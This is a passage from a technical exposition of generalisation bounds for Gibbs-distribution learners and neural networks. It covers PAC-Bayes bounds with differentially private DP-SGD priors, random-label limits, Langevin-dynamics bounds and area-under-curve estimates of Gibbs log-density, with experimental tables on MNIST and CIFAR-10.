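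The requirement is still strict for a large network. In the two-class experiment, $\sigma$ was about 0.064, and $K$ is at most $\tau L_{\max} \approx 980$ nats. If $D = 1$, the KL term grows by at most 45 nats, which is harmless. But with 0.8 million weights, $D = 1$ allows a typical error of only 0.00007 per weight. If every weight is off by 0.01, the KL term can grow by 16,600 nats, and the bound for a training error of 2% rises to at least 30%.

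Nobody knows how to measure $W$ for such a network. Dziugaite and Roy assume that a polynomial number of steps makes $W$ as small as desired, but concede that the hidden constant may grow exponentially with the inverse temperature. The theorem replaces the assumption of exact sampling with a weaker but also unverified one.

### Noisy gradient descent in place of the Gibbs draw

Lampert and colleagues avoid the problem by using a prior that is not a Gibbs distribution. They find the prior's centre with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a standard method for training neural networks privately.

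1. Pick a random batch of images. For MNIST, each image has a 1 in 12 chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each image separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, and add normal noise to the sum.
4. Update the weights using only the noisy sum and earlier weights.

The privacy proof for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss over all steps, as the proof for the path of a Langevin walk does, so it applies to the program as it runs and does not need the weights to converge. DP-SGD satisfies Rényi privacy but not pure privacy, so the penalty comes from the Rényi version of the 2026 max-information bound.

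The experiments use normal priors and posteriors, and gradient descent adjusts the posterior to minimise the bound. The baseline is a prior centred on random weights. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) had used such priors in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* to obtain what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. For ten-class MNIST and a network with 1.2 million weights, Lampert and colleagues report the following averages over three runs, where the complexity term is the whole right-hand side of the bound.

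| Centre of the prior | Training error of the posterior | Complexity term | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.325 |
| DP-SGD, one pass, separate batches | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.273 |
| DP-SGD, random batches | 0.144 | 0.025 | 0.233 |

The posterior with the random prior fits the training data best but has a relative entropy of about 8,000 nats. With the best private prior, the complexity term corresponds to about 1,500 nats, of which 1,224 come from max-information.

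These bounds hold at 95% confidence even though the researchers tuned the method on the training data. They listed up to 100 DP-SGD settings and 10 prior variances in advance, then took a union bound over all the combinations.

On ten-class MNIST, Entropy-SGLD had bounds of roughly 6–11%, compared with 23% for DP-SGD. Much of the difference comes from how strong a privacy guarantee can be proved for each method. An exact draw at $\varepsilon = 0.0327$ would have about 19 nats of max-information. DP-SGD has 1,224 nats, which the same theory would assign to a learner with pure differential privacy at $\varepsilon \approx 0.37$, a value more than ten times as large.

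Lampert and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives bounds for the DP-SGD network and for the posterior built around it.

| Weights | Bound, DP-SGD network | Training error, posterior | Bound, posterior | Bound, random prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,946 | 0.780 | 0.534 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| 5.9 million | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.782 | empty |
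| 13.2 million | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.757 | empty |

With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error of 0.9, and every bound for a private prior is below that. For the two large networks, the bound for a random prior gives no information.

### What loose but valid bounds are worth

Most of the bound for the largest network is training error. The posterior misclassifies 65% of the training images, and the allowance for overfitting adds 11 percentage points. The noise required for the guarantee prevents the network from learning much. The network is too inaccurate to deploy, and Lampert and colleagues warn against reading their results as a guide for practitioners.

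If the goal is only to certify a network, setting data aside works far better. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true risk to 1.2 percentage points above the test error at 95% confidence, however the network was trained. PAC-Bayes bounds can also use held-out data, by training the prior on one part of the data and evaluating the bound on the rest. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) used this method to obtain risk bounds of 1.5% on MNIST, where the test error was 1%, and 18% on CIFAR-10, where it was 14.6%. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), that paper split the data to avoid having to check that the prior was private.

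But splitting the data does little to explain why the network generalises. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the bounds are usually close to what one would get by training on the first part and testing on the second, because the posterior barely differs from the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues leave priors trained this way out of their study for the same reason. Nearly all the learning happens while the prior is trained, and the bound only assesses the result of that training.

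A private prior covers that stage, because the max-information term accounts for everything the prior learned from the sample. The later fitting also lowers the bound. For the network with 13.2 million weights, training error falls from 78% for the DP-SGD network to 65% for the posterior. This adds roughly 700 nats to the complexity term, but the bound still falls from 0.848 to 0.757. This proves that a network with over 200 times as many weights as training images can learn something about new images from a procedure that cannot overfit badly.

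The bound explains generalisation by the noise, so the explanation does not extend to ordinary training, which has no such noise and much lower error. More data alone would not close the gap either, because at a fixed level of privacy, max-information grows in proportion to $n$ and its contribution to the bound stays about the same. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, by this analysis, stronger privacy is the more promising route to a guarantee, and that more data helps mainly by letting a network tolerate more noise.

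## Low temperatures, random labels and bounds that do not use privacy

At $\beta = n$, the privacy bound on the average gap, $\beta/(2n)$, reaches 0.5. On a balanced two-class problem, a classifier with no training errors could still do no better than chance on new data. Neural networks often need $\beta$ larger than $n$ to fit their data. If the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, each weight that the data constrain adds about $1/(2\beta)$ to the average training loss of a Gibbs draw. With 100,000 such weights, getting within 0.01 of the minimum takes $\beta = 5$ million, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Many directions in a real network are nearly flat, so the $\beta$ needed in practice is smaller. A better proof that uses only $\beta$ and $n$ can't help much, because its bound would also have to hold for random labels.

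### What random labels rule out

Suppose each hypothesis is a table that gives a label to every possible email, and the base measure makes all tables equally likely. There are so many possible emails that none occurs twice, and the true labels are coin flips. One more training mistake multiplies a table's weight by $e^{-\beta/n}$, so the Gibbs draw gets each training email wrong with probability $1/(1 + e^{\beta/n})$. It gets half of all new emails wrong. The average gap is therefore

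$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta/n}} = \frac{1}{2}\tanh\frac{\beta}{2n},$$

which is exactly half of the sharpest privacy bound for Gibbs draws, $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$.

| $\beta/n$ | $\varepsilon$ | Privacy bound on the average gap | Training error on coin-flip labels | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.762 | 0.119 | 0.381 |
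| 8 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.500 |

So no bound on the average gap that depends only on $\beta$ and $n$ can be less than half the privacy bound. Letting the bound also depend on the training error does not remove the problem, because at $\beta = 8n$ the table learner has a training error of 0.03% and a true risk of 50%, and any valid bound must allow that combination.

Neural networks behave differently on real labels than on random ones. Dziugaite and Roy trained a fully connected network on MNIST with a Langevin sampler at many inverse temperatures. With random labels, the training error stayed near 90%, the error of guessing among ten classes, while $\beta$ was below 1,000. Once $\beta$ exceeded the number of training images, the network overfitted heavily. With the real labels, the training error approached zero as $\beta$ grew. The gap between training and test error rose for $\beta$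 between $10^4$ and $10^6$ and then shrank. A bound that only increases with $\beta$ cannot reproduce this decrease. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, concludes that a bound can explain such results only if it depends on the data or their distribution.

A PAC-Bayes bound with a private prior meets this condition, because its relative entropy term depends on the data. Dziugaite and Roy tested one on a synthetic set of 50 examples, choosing the prior at an inverse temperature of 1. The bound stayed informative at temperatures where the same network overfitted random labels. It became loose only when $\beta$ was so large that they could no longer estimate the relative entropy well.

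### Direct bounds that grow with β/n

Several bounds for Gibbs distributions do not use privacy. *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), uses PAC-Bayes priors that depend on the unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In a theorem from their 2013 journal paper, restated by Dziugaite and Roy, the prior $P^*$ is itself a Gibbs distribution, proportional to $P(h)\,e^{-\beta L(h)}$, with the true risk in place of the training error. We cannot compute $P^*$, but we need only its relative entropy to the Gibbs distribution $G$.

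1. Add the relative entropies in the two directions. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves
$$\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, G) = \beta\,\bigl[L(G) - L_S(G)\bigr] - \beta\,\bigl[L(P^*) - L_S(P^*)\bigr].$$
2. Write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, P^*)$ and $c$ for $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha)$. The PAC-Bayes bound with prior $P^*$ holds for every distribution at once, including $P^*$ itself. With Pinsker's inequality, it limits the gap of $G$ to $\sqrt{(K + c)/(2n)}$ and that of $P^*$ to $\sqrt{c/(2n)}$ in either direction.
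3. Hence $K \le \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2n}}\bigl(\sqrt{K + c} + \sqrt{c}\bigr)$. The left-hand side equals $(\sqrt{K+c} - \sqrt{c})(\sqrt{K+c} + \sqrt{c})$, so dividing by the common factor gives $\sqrt{K + c} \le \sqrt{c} + \beta/\sqrt{2n}$.

Putting this back into step 2 shows that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the gap averaged over the Gibbs draw is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

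The leading term is the same as in the privacy bound. For the engineer with 10,000 emails and $\beta = 372$, the full bound is 0.039 at 95% confidence, slightly better than the 0.042 that the privacy bound gave for the averaged gap. This bound also fails at low temperatures, for the same reason. In the MNIST experiment where Dziugaite and Roy's private-prior bounds were 0.21 and 0.35, it was 0.26 at an inverse temperature of 3,000 and 1 at 30,000.

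The exact formula for the average gap, $(I + \mathcal{L})/\beta$, where $I$ is the mutual information and $\mathcal{L}$ the lautum information, is not subject to the limit. Aminian and colleagues point out that it still describes the gap as $\beta$ tends to infinity and the Gibbs learner becomes empirical risk minimisation. For the table learner at $\beta = 10n$, $I$ is about $0.69n$ and $\mathcal{L}$ about $4.31n$, so the formula gives the correct gap of 0.50. Both quantities would be smaller if the labels were easier to learn.

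But the engineer can't evaluate the formula without knowing $\mathcal{D}$, and the upper bound derived from it is again $\beta/(2n)$ for losses between 0 and 1. Aminian, Bu and colleagues show in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* that this bound can be divided by $1 + C$, where $C$ is any number known to be at most $\mathcal{L}/I$. For the table learner at $\beta = 10n$, this ratio is 6.2, and setting $C = 6.2$ would lower the bound from 5 to 0.69. But the ratio also depends on $\mathcal{D}$.

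Both of these results need an exact Gibbs draw. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, remove that requirement. They study Langevin diffusion that starts from a draw of the base measure $P$ and has the Gibbs distribution $G$ as a stationary distribution. Let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of the weights at time $t$. The proof rests on a version of the second law of thermodynamics: $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, G)$ never increases. It therefore never exceeds its starting value $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, G)$, and

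$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, G) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}[L_S] - \ln C_S \le \beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P}[L_S] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}[L_S]\bigr).$$

The normalising constant $C_S$ disappears because $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, G)$ equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_S] + \ln C_S$. So the weights can move away from the base measure, in relative entropy, by at most $\beta$ times the reduction in average training loss. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the gap at any time $t$, averaged over $\mu_t$, to

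$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_S] + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With an initial loss of 0.5, this bound is 0.097 for the engineer, more than twice the bound for an exact draw. But it holds whether or not the walk has converged, and it does not depend on the number of weights. Unlike the privacy bound for a whole Langevin path, it needs no limit on the gradients and does not grow with the length of training. Harel and colleagues assume that time is continuous and that the weight decay matches the distribution of the initial weights. With ordinary finite steps, the stationary distribution is usually unknown unless the sampler has an accept-or-reject step, as MALA does.

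The same limit applies to this bound, which is 0.5 at $\beta = n$ and an initial loss of 0.5. On several small two-class image sets, Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the training error plus the bound stayed slightly below 0.5. They say that noise at that level is also useful in practice because it keeps the training error high when the labels are unlearnable, so a low training error does not mislead anyone.

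### The density of a Gibbs draw as an area

A bound that depends on the data can do better. The starting point is a PAC-Bayes bound for one draw. Let $g_\beta(h)$ be the density of the Gibbs distribution relative to $P$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(L_S(h) \,\|\, L(h)\bigr) \le \frac{\ln g_\beta(h) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{n}.$$

The proof starts from the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}}/g_\beta(h)$ over the sample and the Gibbs draw. Dividing by the density turns the average over $G_\beta$ into an average over the base measure $P$, which does not depend on the sample. For a fixed hypothesis, the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound. The gap is small if the drawn hypothesis is not much more likely under the Gibbs distribution than under the base measure.

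Maurer bounds the log-density by the amount of base measure on good hypotheses. For any number $r$,

$$\ln g_\beta(h) \le \beta r + \ln\frac{1}{P\{h' : L_S(h') \le L_S(h) + r\}}.$$

Taking $r = 1$ gives the worst case, $\beta$. But if the hypotheses with the lowest training error have positive probability under $P$, we can take $r = 0$, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on temperature. With the engineer's 1,000 classifiers, for example, the log-density is at most $\ln 1{,}000$. The result supports the common belief that networks at wide minima generalise well, since wide minima have more probability under $P$.

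That probability is hard to measure. Maurer considers a problem like MNIST with 10,000 examples, a test error of 1% and $\beta \approx 10^5$. His bound is consistent with these numbers if hypotheses with training error below 0.001 have a total probability of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$. This is a modest requirement, but the probability is far too small to check by drawing networks from $P$ and counting those with such low training error.

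Maurer and colleagues found a way to measure the log-density itself. Write $C_\beta$ for the normalising constant at inverse temperature $\beta$, so that $\ln g_\beta(h) = -\beta L_S(h) - \ln C_\beta$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\bigl(-\ln C_\beta\bigr) = \frac{1}{C_\beta}\int L_S(h')\, e^{-\beta L_S(h')}\, P(dh') = \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim G_\beta}[L_S(h')],$$

the mean training error at that temperature. Since $C_0 = 1$, integrating from 0 to $\beta$ gives

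$$\ln g_\beta(h) = \int_0^\beta \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{h' \sim G_\gamma}[L_S(h')] - L_S(h)\Bigr)\, d\gamma.$$

Averaging over $h$ turns the left-hand side into $\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta \,\|\, P)$. The identity is well known in statistical mechanics. For a hypothesis with no training errors, the log-density is simply the area $A$ under the curve of mean training error against inverse temperature, and its true risk satisfies

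$$L(h) \le 1 - \exp\Bigl(-\frac{A + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\alpha)}{n}\Bigr).$$

This separates true from random labels even when the final training error is zero for both. For the table learner the curve is $1/(1 + e^{\gamma/n})$, and the area under it approaches $n \ln 2$. With 10,000 emails that is 6,931 nats, and the bound on the true risk is 0.50, which is the actual risk for coin-flip labels. If the curve fell ten times as fast with some other labels and hypotheses, the area would be 693 nats and the bound would be 0.068 at 95% confidence. At $\beta = 100{,}000$, where $\varepsilon$ is 20, both learners make less than one training mistake on average, but they differ in how quickly their training error fell at higher temperatures. Once the curve is close to zero, lowering the temperature adds almost nothing to the area, so the bound stops growing with $\beta$.

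The same idea tightens the result of Harel and colleagues. As a Langevin walk approaches its Gibbs distribution, the bound on the relative entropy of the walk's distribution to $P$ decreases from $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_S]$ towards the area.

### Experiments with β up to eight times n

To estimate the area, Maurer and colleagues ran a Langevin sampler at inverse temperatures of 0, 500, 1,000 and so on, doubling up to 64,000. They multiplied the width of each interval by the mean training loss at its left end, which can only overestimate the area because the true curve never rises. They used 8,000 training examples in two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles). With a loss between 0 and 1, an exact draw at $\beta = 64{,}000$ would have $\varepsilon = 16$, so the privacy bound would be vacuous.

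On MNIST with true labels, the training error of a network with two hidden layers fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by $\beta = 500$ and to 0.1 by $\beta = 1{,}000$. With random labels it fell much more slowly and was about 0.1 at $\beta = 64{,}000$, where the bound was correctly above 0.5. The table gives the results for true labels at 99% confidence. Its second column is a correction factor for errors in the sampler.

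| Data and network | Correction factor | Bound at $\beta = 1{,}000$ | Test error at $\beta = 64{,}000$ | Bound at $\beta = 64{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.055 | 0.131 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.178 | 0.281 |
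| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.090 | 0.203 |

LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks. On each data set, the networks' bounds at $\beta = 1{,}000$ are already in the same order as their test errors at $\beta = 64{,}000$.

On the full ten-class MNIST, the bound was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034, and 0.203 for a convolutional network with a test error of 0.018. For the same architectures, the best bounds with data-independent priors in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* were 0.316 and 0.217, for networks with test errors of 0.092 and 0.051.

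The comparison is not quite fair, because the new bounds rest on a heuristic, while the older ones are proved. The theorem is rigorous for exact Gibbs draws. For a sampler's output, it needs an extra term for the distance to the Gibbs distribution, and no known guarantee makes that term small at practical step sizes. Instead of bounding this term, Maurer and colleagues calibrate the area on random labels. They train the same network on the same images with shuffled labels, for which the true error in a two-class problem is one half. They then find the smallest factor that, when multiplied by the random-label area, gives a bound of at least one half at every temperature. They multiply the true-label area by the same factor to get the reported bound.

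This procedure uses no test data, but every factor in the table is below 1, so the calibration always lowers the bound. For LeNet-5 it shrinks the area to about a twelfth of its original size. The justification assumes that the sampler distorts both areas in the same proportion and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. If the bound is not tight, the real relative entropy for random labels can be larger than the calibrated area, and the calibrated bound for true labels may be too low.

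Maurer and colleagues support the proportionality assumption with an argument about Bayesian linear regression, where the label-dependent part of the relative entropy stays constant as $\beta$ grows and the rest grows logarithmically. The assumption holds in that limit, but only because the areas for true and random labels become nearly equal, which is the opposite of what happens in the experiments. Repeating the runs with ten random seeds gave factors of $0.75 \pm 0.02$ for MNIST and $0.84 \pm 0.02$ for CIFAR-10, so the procedure is at least reproducible. The calibrated bounds were above the test error in every case tried. Maurer and colleagues describe the bounds' tightness as a purely experimental finding that still needs a theoretical explanation.

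### Learners that generalise without being private

Other evidence besides these networks also suggests that privacy is unnecessary for generalisation. Picking the best of 1,000 classifiers is not private in general, and a Gibbs draw for the mean of unbounded data has infinite $\varepsilon$, yet both have small average generalisation gaps. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that a better algorithm would not always add privacy, because for some problems no accurate learner can be strongly private, although all accurate learners generalise.

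For each place in the training set, a coin flip decides which of two drawn candidate points the learner trains on. An observer sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two candidates and tries to guess the result of the flip. On average, the loss on the unused candidate exceeds the loss on the used one by the generalisation gap.

Yueksel studies linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most 1, with a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss, in a dimension at least proportional to $n$. Every such predictor has an average gap of at most $4G/\sqrt{n}$, where $G$ limits the slope of the loss, because short weight vectors cannot fit much noise. But if a learner is accurate on a whole family of simple distributions, with only about as many data points as that accuracy requires, the loss differences reveal a number of bits proportional to $n$ on at least one of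 those distributions.

The simplest such learner outputs the mean of the training points. Training on a point lowers the loss on it by only about $1/n$, so overfitting is negligible. In the experiments, which used 64 times as many dimensions as data points, the other variation in the loss difference was only about half that size, so the sign of the difference usually revealed the coin. For sample sizes from 50 to 3,000, the observer gained about 0.9 bits per coin, while the average gap was about $1/n$. Information bounds that scale with the range of the loss were above 2 in these runs and reached 6,290 times the gap.

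The same argument limits privacy. If the learner is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, the average advantage of training on a point is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ times the typical size of a loss difference, plus $2G\delta$. Accuracy within $\tau$ of the best predictor forces the advantage to be at least of order $\tau$ and keeps the typical size of the differences to order $\tau$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives

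$$e^{\varepsilon} - 1 \ge c - \frac{2G\delta}{\tau}$$

for a positive constant $c$ that does not depend on $n$. Unless $\delta$ is at least of order $\tau$, therefore, $\varepsilon$ cannot shrink as the sample grows, and a bound such as $\varepsilon/4$ stays constant while the true gap goes to zero. Yueksel proves this only for linear predictors in high dimension, at the smallest sample size that allows the accuracy. That is enough to show that strong privacy is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary.

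### What privacy still offers

The privacy bound on the gap and the area bound both hold for every distribution. The engineer knows $\varepsilon$, and therefore the privacy bound, before collecting any data, but has to run the sampler at a series of temperatures to find the value of the area bound.

Privacy also lets the engineer choose the test loss after seeing the filter. The exact formula and the theorem of Lever and colleagues cover only the loss in the exponent, while the bounds of Harel and Maurer and their colleagues allow a different loss for testing. With a private draw, the engineer can look at the chosen filter, notice that it seems weak on phishing, and then decide to measure the error on phishing emails. The bound on the gap still holds, because the new loss depends on the data only through the private output.

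If the next step uses the emails again and is also private, the two values of $\varepsilon$ add up, whatever algorithm that step uses. The engineer can therefore set a total in advance and choose each analysis after seeing the results of the previous one. The log-densities of successive Gibbs draws add up similarly, but each draw would need its own estimate of the area, and the engineer would know the total only at the end.

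Finally, the direct bounds do not protect the people whose data the learner uses. At $\varepsilon = 16$, replacing one person's record may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to nine million, even if the network generalises well.
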